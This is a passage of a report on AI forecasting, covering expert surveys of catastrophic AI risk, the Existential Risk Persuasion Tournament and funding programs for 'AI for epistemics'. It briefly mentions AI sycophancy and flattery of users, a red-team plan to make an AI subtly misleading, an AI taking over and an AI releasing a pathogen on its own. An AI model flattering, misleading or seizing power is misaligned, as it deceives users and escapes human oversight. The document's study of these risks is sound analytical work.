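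Over-reliance on AI is also at the center of a dispute about a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI for the school strike, but the cause is not established, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,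 said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. If the officials are right, the case shows that a human check may achieve little when people have to approve targets that quickly using old information. It doesn't show whether AI forecasts are accurate or useful, because Maven is a targeting aid.

### Testing an adviser that finds overlooked questions

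Researchers have hardly tested the other tool in the 2021 proposal, an adviser that raises crucial considerations, and the closest experiments were designed to measure something else.

Ming gave 30 people a small model that withheld answers and asked questions to prompt their reasoning. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of the 42 who had ordinary models, a difference that could easily be chance. The users who would probably have copied an answer forecast no better than people without AI. Users disliked the model, rating it about 1 or 2 out of 10. Ming scored only their forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model asked about anything they had missed.

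Byun and Wilder told language models to concentrate on factors that other forecasters might have overlooked. This made the models' errors less similar to people's, but didn't consistently remove the overlap. The result suggests that models can, to some extent, consider less obvious factors when asked. But a model could also make different errors by concentrating on factors that don't matter.

Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options and propose their own. The models did so in 40 of 136 answers, but the experts who wrote the scenarios could match most of the proposals to a listed option. The models usually combined options or added conditions. In arms control, where the only choices were to cooperate or refuse, 14 of 24 answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which is sensible advice but would be obvious to a diplomat.

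A proper test could not reward long lists of possible dangers. An adviser that named 200 would probably include the important one, but no leader could look into them all. Past crises also make poor tests, because historians have already written about what leaders missed. A model asked to advise Kennedy in September 1962 may have been trained on Sherman Kent's later account of the analysts' mistakes.

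One partial solution is to measure how much a suggestion would change a forecast. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a crisis will escalate, and an adviser asks whether the adversary's leader fears a coup. The officials think there is a 30% chance that the leader does, and that escalation is 50% likely if so and about 7% likely if not. If these estimates are right, learning the answer would improve their expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.12, while a question whose answer wouldn't change the forecast would not improve the score.

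However, this method would undervalue warnings about rare disasters, because raising the estimated chance of nuclear war from, say, 1% to 3% barely changes the Brier score. The method also depends on the officials' own estimates, which may be wrong for the same reasons the officials missed the question.

Researchers could instead run a crisis exercise, give half the teams an AI adviser, and have experts judge the teams' plans without knowing which teams had the adviser. That would test whether the advice improved decisions, at least in the judges' opinion. But Ming points out that the fluency of AI-assisted writing can sway expert judges, so someone would first have to rewrite all the plans in the same style.

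## Forecasting catastrophes: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and later expert panels

The contests between AI systems and superforecasters mostly used questions that resolved within months, and few were about disasters. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war, engineered epidemics or human extinction come mainly from surveys of people, and the Forecasting Research Institute has run several of the largest. These surveys show what experts and skilled forecasters believe, but it is much harder to find out which of them are right.

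### The 2022 tournament

The institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of whom specialized in AI, nuclear weapons or biology. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that discussed the forecasts and wrote up the best arguments for low, middling and high estimates. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

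Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast well. In 2022, the institute had no way to check forecasts about years as distant as 2100. For dates after 2030, it asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say and rewarded those who came closest, a method called reciprocal scoring.

These were the median probabilities for 2100. The figures for AI come from a post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, those for nuclear weapons from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

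| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The institute asked about extinction from pathogens in a separate survey without discussion, because it worried that participants might describe dangerous methods. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.012%, and the median among the seven biology experts who answered was 1.01%, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute.

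Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts on AI. Participants in a follow-up survey gave estimates assuming that artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or that transforms the world as profoundly) would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

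Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence to support what they already thought, since no result would prove them wrong any time soon. In support of this, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

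The tournament also faced practical obstacles. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and struggling through hastily written notes. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes a strong interest in existential risk. The institute had also recruited some of the experts through organizations that work on existential risk, so the experts' medians probably overstate how worried a typical specialist was.

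Reciprocal scoring seems to support the superforecasters' view. The AI experts who best predicted other people's answers gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but there were only five of them. The superforecasters' advantage in predicting answers came mostly from predicting one another's, which may only mean that they belong to a small community and had often discussed such questions. The method also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

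### The first 38 results

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
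| AI's score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one result than to four. On any single question, the experts gave the actual outcome only two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

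The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. On these questions, experts in both AI and climate expected faster progress than superforecasters did, so the AI experts' greater accuracy may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

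Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. However, individual participants did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These two rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

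### What near-term accuracy says about 2100

The results on AI are a reason to give the superforecasters' long-run estimates less weight. One of the main arguments for low risk in the tournament was that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time. AI has since improved much faster than the superforecasters expected, so those who relied on this argument should now be more worried. Based on their answers to the follow-up survey, though, their median estimate would rise only to 1% even if they became certain that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. To go higher, they would also have to doubt their other reasons for a low estimate, such as the belief that killing everyone would be extremely difficult.

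The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This is the main evidence against drawing conclusions about 2100. The correlations may be low partly because 38 questions measure skill poorly, and a poor measure weakens any correlation. A deeper problem is that the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions, so the answers to those questions couldn't show which side was right.

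*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* gives some reason to think that short-range skill carries over to longer-range forecasts. It reports that accuracy fell faster as the time horizon lengthened on topics where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. But it also shows how much a comparison can depend on one event. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated it.

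### Why catastrophes are hard to score

Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to every event on a list, another gives 1%, and the events are unrelated. If 1% is right, the chance that none of 300 events happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Researchers would therefore need about 300 questions, with none of the events happening, to reject 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Even with that many questions, the test would often fail to reject 1% when 0.1% is right, because there would be a 26% chance that at least one of the events happens.

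A more reliable test would use about 475 questions and favor the forecaster who said 0.1% if at most one event happened. This rule would give the wrong answer about 5% of the time if 1% is right and 8% of the time if 0.1% is right. With one question a year about a global catastrophe, the test would take nearly five centuries.

The Brier score barely separates a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1% until an event happens. Each time nothing happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001 respectively. When an event does happen, they score 0.980 and 0.998. About 180 questions without an event cancel out the first forecaster's advantage from one event.

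Researchers could collect results faster by asking about smaller rare events, such as a coup in each of a hundred countries. That would show who forecasts coups well, but the best forecaster of coups may know little about engineered viruses. One regional crisis could also cause several coups, so the outcomes would not all be independent, and researchers would need more than 475 questions.

Past events don't give an agreed starting point either. According to Williams, teams in the tournament usually put the historical rate of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on which centuries and epidemics they counted. A rate of 0.3% implies a 21% chance by 2100. Most participants forecast a lower chance because of modern medicine. For most questions about biological weapons, they counted only confirmed attacks of the size being asked about. That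 gave a rate of zero, which can't be the right forecast.

Extinction creates a further problem, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. A forecaster who believes there is a 6% chance of extinction can collect a reward only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 0% gets the best Brier score. The Brier score is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule, since forecasters do best by saying 0% whatever they believe.

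For catastrophes that leave survivors, the timing of the score can instead push forecasts up. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines whether proper scoring rules still encourage honesty when an event could happen at any time. As in Metaculus's ten-year example, a question about nuclear war by 2100 can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 10% and cares half as much about a score that arrives at the deadline as about one that arrives soon. They would maximize their expected score by answering 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%.

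Forecasts can also change what happens. If a forecaster warns of a 10% chance of disaster and governments respond with safeguards that cut it to 1%, the disaster will probably not happen and the warning will look exaggerated. If governments abandon safeguards because of a low forecast, the risk could rise above that forecast.

People's estimates of very small probabilities may not mean much. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that members of the public gave estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, but the institute hadn't measured it.

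### AI and the risk of an engineered epidemic

The tournament asked how likely each disaster was overall, so participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. Williams suggested asking instead for conditional forecasts, which assume that a particular policy is in place. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, also recommends conditional forecasts, because leaders need to know whether an action would change the risk.

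The institute tried this approach in a study of AI and biological risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median depended heavily on what they supposed about AI:

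| Supposition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so cutting its probability from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 850 lives a year on average.

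Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. One advantage of conditional forecasts is that the experts' estimate of what would follow could still be right, even though they were wrong about when AI would reach this level. If so, the risk without further safeguards is closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

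However, a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of its condition. If AI can match top virologists, it is probably also advancing in other areas, some of which could make an attack easier and others could help stop an epidemic. The 1.5% may reflect all of these advances. Likewise, a government may have required DNA companies to check their orders because of a frightening incident, which would be a sign of greater danger.

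Researchers also won't be able to tell from what happens in 2028 whether the experts were right, because an epidemic that year is unlikely whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. By the standard that required 300 questions to reject a probability of 1%, they would need about 200 years without such an epidemic to reject an annual risk of 1.5%. They will also never learn what would have happened in 2028 under the suppositions that don't come true.

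### Breaking a catastrophe into smaller questions

Another approach is to divide the risk into parts, such as probability and death toll, that critics can examine and dispute separately. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses tests of AI capabilities to estimate the risk from a lone attacker. It concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

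Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave similar median estimates, though all were very uncertain. This is only mild support, since the reviewers may have anchored on the analysis's numbers.

Some parts can also resolve within a year or two. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Biotech capability questions* cover the number of new virology graduates and the amount of early funding for biotechnology companies. These questions are easy to score, but their connection to catastrophe is uncertain. For example, having more virologists could raise the risk of someone making a dangerous virus or improve the chances of stopping one.

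Smaller questions can also miss the source of a disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory leaks and bioweapon attacks, but their estimates of extinction risk from pathogens differed by a factor of more than 80. Williams suggests that one group may not have connected its overall estimate with the specific dangers, or that the experts were thinking of something the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own.

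In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the debate over AI risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

Such questions are hard to find because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If an event would raise a skeptic's estimate from 0.12% to 5%, the skeptic can't think it has more than a 2.4% chance of happening, because 2.4% of 5% is already 0.12%. So skeptics hardly expect to see any early sign that would alarm them. Such a sign would be strong evidence against their view, but its absence would give them almost no reason to change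 their estimate.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also repeatedly surveyed the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to show how their views change. Many of the questions resolve within a few years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's first forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

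In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, a new result put the figure at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Both experts and superforecasters now expect AI to affect society more than they did in 2025, and the superforecasters' estimates have risen more.

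In May and June 2026 panelists gave conditional forecasts of catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance that AI would cause one:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
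| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The difference doesn't by itself show that slowing AI down would be better, since the experts also expected rapid progress to save lives. In the next survey, they forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

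Researchers will be able to score forecasts of smaller disasters sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts thought there was an even chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by then.

Even questions that resolve soon can fail to cover important events. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count toward the question because Anthropic had already released the models.

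The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the institute had misdescribed an early LEAP question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. It had asked what share of panelists would choose each description in 2030, but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panelist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

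### AI forecasters and distant disasters

Researchers have barely begun to test AI forecasters on questions like these. Alexander's questions about colds and an AI treaty were informal, and the answers can't be scored for years. ForecastBench includes some questions that look up to ten years ahead, but the oldest ten-year questions won't resolve until 2034.

An AI forecaster's success in matching superforecasters on short-term questions may also be weaker evidence that it can forecast AI risk, because superforecasters did poorly on AI progress. A system that copied their reasoning in 2022 would have given the Olympiad result about a 2% chance. AI forecasters may have better information about AI than the superforecasters had, but nobody has shown that they avoid the same mistake.

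AI could still help find questions whose answers would change people's minds. Finding them means estimating a risk under hundreds of different suppositions, which exhausts human forecasters but which AI can do quickly. Researchers can check whether the AI's estimates contradict one another, but not whether most of the conditional estimates are accurate.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. These include how many health emergencies will kill at least 10,000 people and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Developers could have their systems answer these questions now. For a fair comparison, they would also need new forecasts from experts and superforecasters, who answered in 2022 without the four years of news since then.

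## Funders' calls for AI for epistemics, and the closing of a forecasting fund

The 2021 proposal was about helping political and military leaders in a crisis. From 2024, several researchers and funders took up "AI for epistemics", which had the wider aim of helping AI companies and the public reason well too. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 to $10 million in one round of grants for such projects. It stopped accepting applications in February 2026, and less than three weeks later announced it was winding down its forecasting fund.

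### The case for a wider program

In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden (2024) listed forecasting as one of three subjects on which people would soon need good AI advice. The second was philosophy, because a leader who knows what will happen must still decide what ought to happen, for example whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration. The third was manipulation, which an AI could counter by spotting dishonest tactics in a conversation, perhaps with another AI. Finnveden also suggested smaller tools that would check facts as a person reads, search someone's views for contradictions, or turn a vague claim into a measurable one.

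The argument for AI for epistemics is that an AI catastrophe would probably happen by mistake. Very few people want AI to seize power, so if it does, the most likely reason is that people underestimated the risk. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Finnveden estimated that the chance of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This personal estimate does not address how accurate any tool could make people's beliefs, or whether people would act on them.

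Finnveden expected companies to neglect some of this work because AI learns fastest where feedback is quick and clear. Developers can easily train a model to write code because they can quickly check whether a program runs. But a judgment about whether releasing a technology will cause a disaster takes years to check, draws on messy evidence from many fields, and often has political implications. AI might therefore become very good at building dangerous technologies before it can give good advice about them.

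The essay gives two tests for choosing projects. More computing power alone should not solve the problem, and companies should not already have strong reasons to work on it. Making AI better at long tasks fails the second test. Finnveden favored experiments to find out which kinds of argument lead people to the truth when the answer is hard to check, and systems that write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions.

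Accurate short-term forecasting passes these tests less easily than it did in 2024, because several companies have built good forecasters and better general-purpose models have also improved forecasting. Companies' reasons to study which arguments mislead people are less obvious.

They also have little reason to work on forecasts that won't resolve for years. For these, Finnveden proposed that researchers first use questions that resolve in one to twelve months to learn which kinds of reasoning work well. The researchers would describe their findings in terms people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to succeed, and forecasters would apply them to more distant questions. Another team would try to make the AI subtly misleading, to see whether people who relied on its advice noticed. The plan would produce evidence within a year, but it assumes that reasoning that works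 over six months also works over ten years, which nobody has shown.

Finnveden also considered whether anyone would use AI forecasts, given that few institutions had adopted human ones. Finnveden guessed that forecasting methods helped people, but not enough for outsiders using them to outcompete established professionals, and that professions change their habits slowly. AI developers already measure their systems with numbers, and a large enough advantage over human experts would give institutions a strong reason to switch. To encourage adoption, Finnveden wanted demonstrations for governments and AI companies, and eventually teams inside the companies, where the most capable models would be.

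Forethought's later essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives less weight to the risk that nobody will build the tools. As AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power should be able to build strong tools quickly. The harder problems would then be getting people to trust the right tools and checking that the tools lead people towards the truth.

Forethought expects these problems to vary by subject. Forecasting, except over the very long run, is the easiest case because people can eventually check forecasts against outcomes, investors are probably already interested, and a good record should attract users. Tracking misinformation is harder because a tool for it could gain enormous influence before anyone knew whether it deserved to. Commercial incentives could make the problem worse, since a mediocre tool that many people trust might recommend itself and disparage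 its rivals. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, is harder still because people can't easily tell whether an explanation is right or merely satisfying, so a system that learns from their approval may become persuasive instead of accurate.

On this view, forecasting needs charitable funding less than the other kinds of tool do, except for a few shared resources, such as language models trained only on text from before a given date. Researchers could test these models on later events without leakage.

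### Coefficient Giving's two halves

Coefficient Giving first announced its request for proposals under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto were its main authors, with substantial input from Finnveden. They expected a typical grant to be $100,000 to $1 million for a project lasting six months to two years. Companies and individuals could apply, but had to meet a higher standard than nonprofits.

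The request was split between AI for forecasting and "AI for sound reasoning", which covered research on whether models reason well and tools that help people do so. The funder was more confident about forecasting and expected to support more projects there. It was mainly interested in decisions that could lead to global catastrophes, but expected only a minority of projects to deal with these directly. It reasoned that methods for forecasting and reasoning well carry over from one subject to another. It also considered the risk of making AI more capable in general, and judged that the work was more likely to do good.

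### Accurate forecasts and relevant ones

The request called for forecasts that were more accurate or more relevant. It defined accuracy by proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score. A relevant forecast helps someone make a decision that affects many people.

This excludes many forecasts about important events. Coefficient Giving gave the examples of a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, and the forecast for average global temperature in ten years rising by 0.1°C. It considered these subjects very important but thought the new forecasts would not change what most people do. It expected forecasts of emissions under a particular carbon tax, or of hurricanes in particular regions, to be useful more often.

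A more accurate forecast may be worth nothing to a decision-maker, because many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Imagine that an AI company can spend $10 million on a safeguard that would prevent an accident costing $100 million. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 10%. The table shows what the company would gain from correcting two different mistakes:

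| Company's forecast | Right probability | Improvement in expected Brier score | Change in decision | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 60% | 0.0225 | None | $0 |
| 8% | 12% | 0.0016 | Buys the safeguard | $2 million |

The first correction improves the Brier score about fourteen times as much as the second, but only the second saves money. A developer who trains a forecaster only for its Brier score could therefore put most of the effort into improvements that don't affect this decision. A different threshold could reverse the result, so judging a forecast's relevance requires knowing what decision it is for. The election forecast, for example, could matter a lot to a party deciding where to campaign.

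This makes relevance hard to benchmark. Coefficient Giving invited proposals for benchmarks that measure it but offered no formula. It wanted new accuracy benchmarks only if applicants could make a strong case that these would improve on existing ones such as ForecastBench.

Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the same difficulty in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*, writing that fitting conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs remains a big challenge. He expects AI to help, because policy researchers could ask it exactly the question they care about and give it confidential documents, which they can't do on a public forecasting site.

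### Tools for using a forecast

Several of the tools in the request would connect a forecast to a decision. For example, an official might ask what a new law on synthetic DNA would achieve overall, which is too vague to forecast. A question decomposition tool would break the question into measurable parts, such as how many companies will be checking their customers by 2028 and how many orders they will refuse. Coefficient Giving thought this especially important for catastrophes, where people rarely get direct feedback on their forecasts.

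A model builder would then write a small program or diagram that links the parts. Someone who disagreed with one assumption could change that number and see how the result changed. This would have improved FutureSearch's forecast about colds, which listed the steps that had to succeed without giving a probability for each. The funder cited SquiggleAI as an existing tool that writes such programs, in a language designed for estimates. A model can still leave out something important, and a precise-looking diagram may make that harder to notice.

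Another tool would write rationales, which explain a forecast in words and can suit readers with different backgrounds. The funder thought that a good track record was often not enough to persuade decision-makers. But in one of the experiments on AI advice, explanations also made people accept more wrong answers. A rationale is most useful if it helps readers find mistakes, and it could persuade more officials without doing that.

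The request also included scenario planning, in which a tool would describe possible events and the decisions people might have to make in response. The funder was unsure whether AI could yet run a coherent simulation of a crisis in real time. Scenario planning is the forecasting tool closest to the adviser in the 2021 proposal, because it might raise a possibility that nobody had asked about.

### Errors that don't hurt sales

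The argument for the second half of the request was that AI companies would correct obvious mistakes but might leave subtler ones. A lawyer will stop paying for a model that invents court cases, but may never notice that a model's answer changes when the question hints at the answer the lawyer wants. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, is a clearer case because users often enjoy a little flattery, which gives companies a reason to keep it.

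Coefficient Giving proposed several ways to test for such problems:

- Ask the same question in different words, and check whether the wording pushes the answer towards a political position.
- Check whether the model contradicts itself or breaks the laws of probability.
- Ask the model to justify an answer, then change the factor it cited and see whether the answer changes. If a model says it rejected a site for a dam because of earthquakes, it should reconsider when the earthquakes are removed from the description.
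- Measure whether people are better informed after talking to the model.

The last test is the most direct, because a model could pass the others and still leave its users with false beliefs. It is also the most expensive, because it requires human participants. The funder wanted the results on public websites, with new models added as companies released them, and hoped that developers would compete to improve.

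The tools in this half included a fact tracer, which would follow a claim through its sources to its origin. An argument analyzer would separate a text into premises and conclusions and look for errors. An arbitrator would help people on opposite sides of a dispute understand each other, and one version would read their debate and suggest bets they could make. These bets would connect general reasoning back to forecasting by turning disagreements into questions that will eventually have answers.

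Some of these tools are much easier to evaluate than others. Anyone can check whether a fact tracer has found an earlier source. An argument analyzer is more like the 2021 proposal's adviser, because someone must judge whether the flaw it found is real and matters. Coefficient Giving said it was much less certain about this half and would not be surprised if the best projects were ones it hadn't listed.

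### The end of the Forecasting Fund

The funder closed applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

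Neither notice gave a reason. A general shortage of money seems unlikely, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), dated 12 March, reports that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026. The letter, which doesn't mention the Forecasting Fund, also reports that the organization's spending on technical AI safety had more than tripled in a year, from $46 million to $157 million.

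People outside the funder also criticized forecasting grants. The forecaster Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the money had produced no tangible results. Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter on forecasting and whose own grant was not going to be renewed, wrote in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) that the weak connection between forecasts and decisions was one of the field's biggest historical problems. The funder's demand for relevance shows that it knew about this problem, but not that the problem led to the closure.

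The funder still listed both forecasting and AI for epistemics in a continuing call for courses, fellowships and events, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice posted by a University of Washington research center on 19 March.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a list of the proposals it funded under the request. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the $8 to $10 million it spent, how it divided the money between forecasting and reasoning, or what the projects have produced. If it made grants in spring 2026, the longest projects would run until 2028, so the lack of results so far is only weak evidence that they failed.

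The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which made tools of this kind, has stopped developing them. It created the Squiggle language, on which the funder's example of a model builder is based. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, its founder, Ozzie Gooen, announced that QURI would keep its main software running but do no new research. Gooen was leaving for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, and mentioned limited computing budgets and a growing concern that powerful AI might arrive soon. In a discussion below the announcement, Gooen said that raising money had also been hard. Two large funders, the FTX Future Fund and then Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, had taken an interest in this kind of work, "but both closed fairly quickly".

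Squiggle was useful to a small group of researchers, but Gooen doubted that it could support a large company, especially as language models became more capable. This fits Finnveden's argument that the market will neglect some valuable tools, but it could also mean that general-purpose models were starting to do the same job.

### Other calls and a fellowship

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, has a call titled *Automating Research and Forecasting*, which it reviews every quarter. The call covers forecasting and the automation of science, from reading papers to designing and running experiments, and includes parts of AI safety research. The institute argues that people can't keep forecasts up to date on every important technology and how these technologies affect one another, while AI forecasting systems could run around the clock.

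Like Coefficient Giving, the institute wants forecasts that decision-makers can act on. It puts more emphasis on who controls the tools, and favors open-source software to prevent a concentration of power. It also wants forecasting systems for institutions to have audit trails and version control, so that an official could later check which sources and system version produced a forecast. Its past projects include an open-source assistant for human forecasters and a test of whether debate between AI agents improves their forecasts. The institute describes these projects' aims but not their results. Its named grantees include Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus.

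The Future of Life Foundation supported people who were just starting through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which ran for twelve weeks from July 2025 and paid each fellow $25,000 to $50,000 to work on pilot projects. The fellowship covered tools for "coordination and epistemics", meaning tools that help people cooperate as well as form accurate beliefs. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better*, Oly Sourbut, a researcher at the foundation, discussed fact-checking by large groups, scenario planning and standards for honest AI reasoning.

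At least one person connected with the fellowship has built a scenario-planning tool. Sempere, who met Gordon Brander there, says Brander used AI assistants to write the first version of an app called Deep Future. The app asks the user questions about a possible future, then returns an analysis of the forces involved and how they are connected. It closely resembles the scenario tool that Coefficient Giving wanted. Sempere was very impressed, but a friend's reaction can't show whether the app helps people plan better.

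EA Funds launched the most recent of these programs, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026 to succeed its Long-Term Future Fund, which used to support QURI. The new fund focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance, with forecasting as a supporting field. Forecasting projects therefore compete with projects that work on AI risk directly.

| Program | Money | Place of forecasting |
|---|---|---|
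| Coefficient Giving's request | $8–10 million planned; typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million | One of two halves, and the one expected to receive more grants |
| Foresight Institute's call | $4.5–5.5 million a year in total; typical grants of $10,000 to over $300,000 | One of two subjects, alongside automated research |
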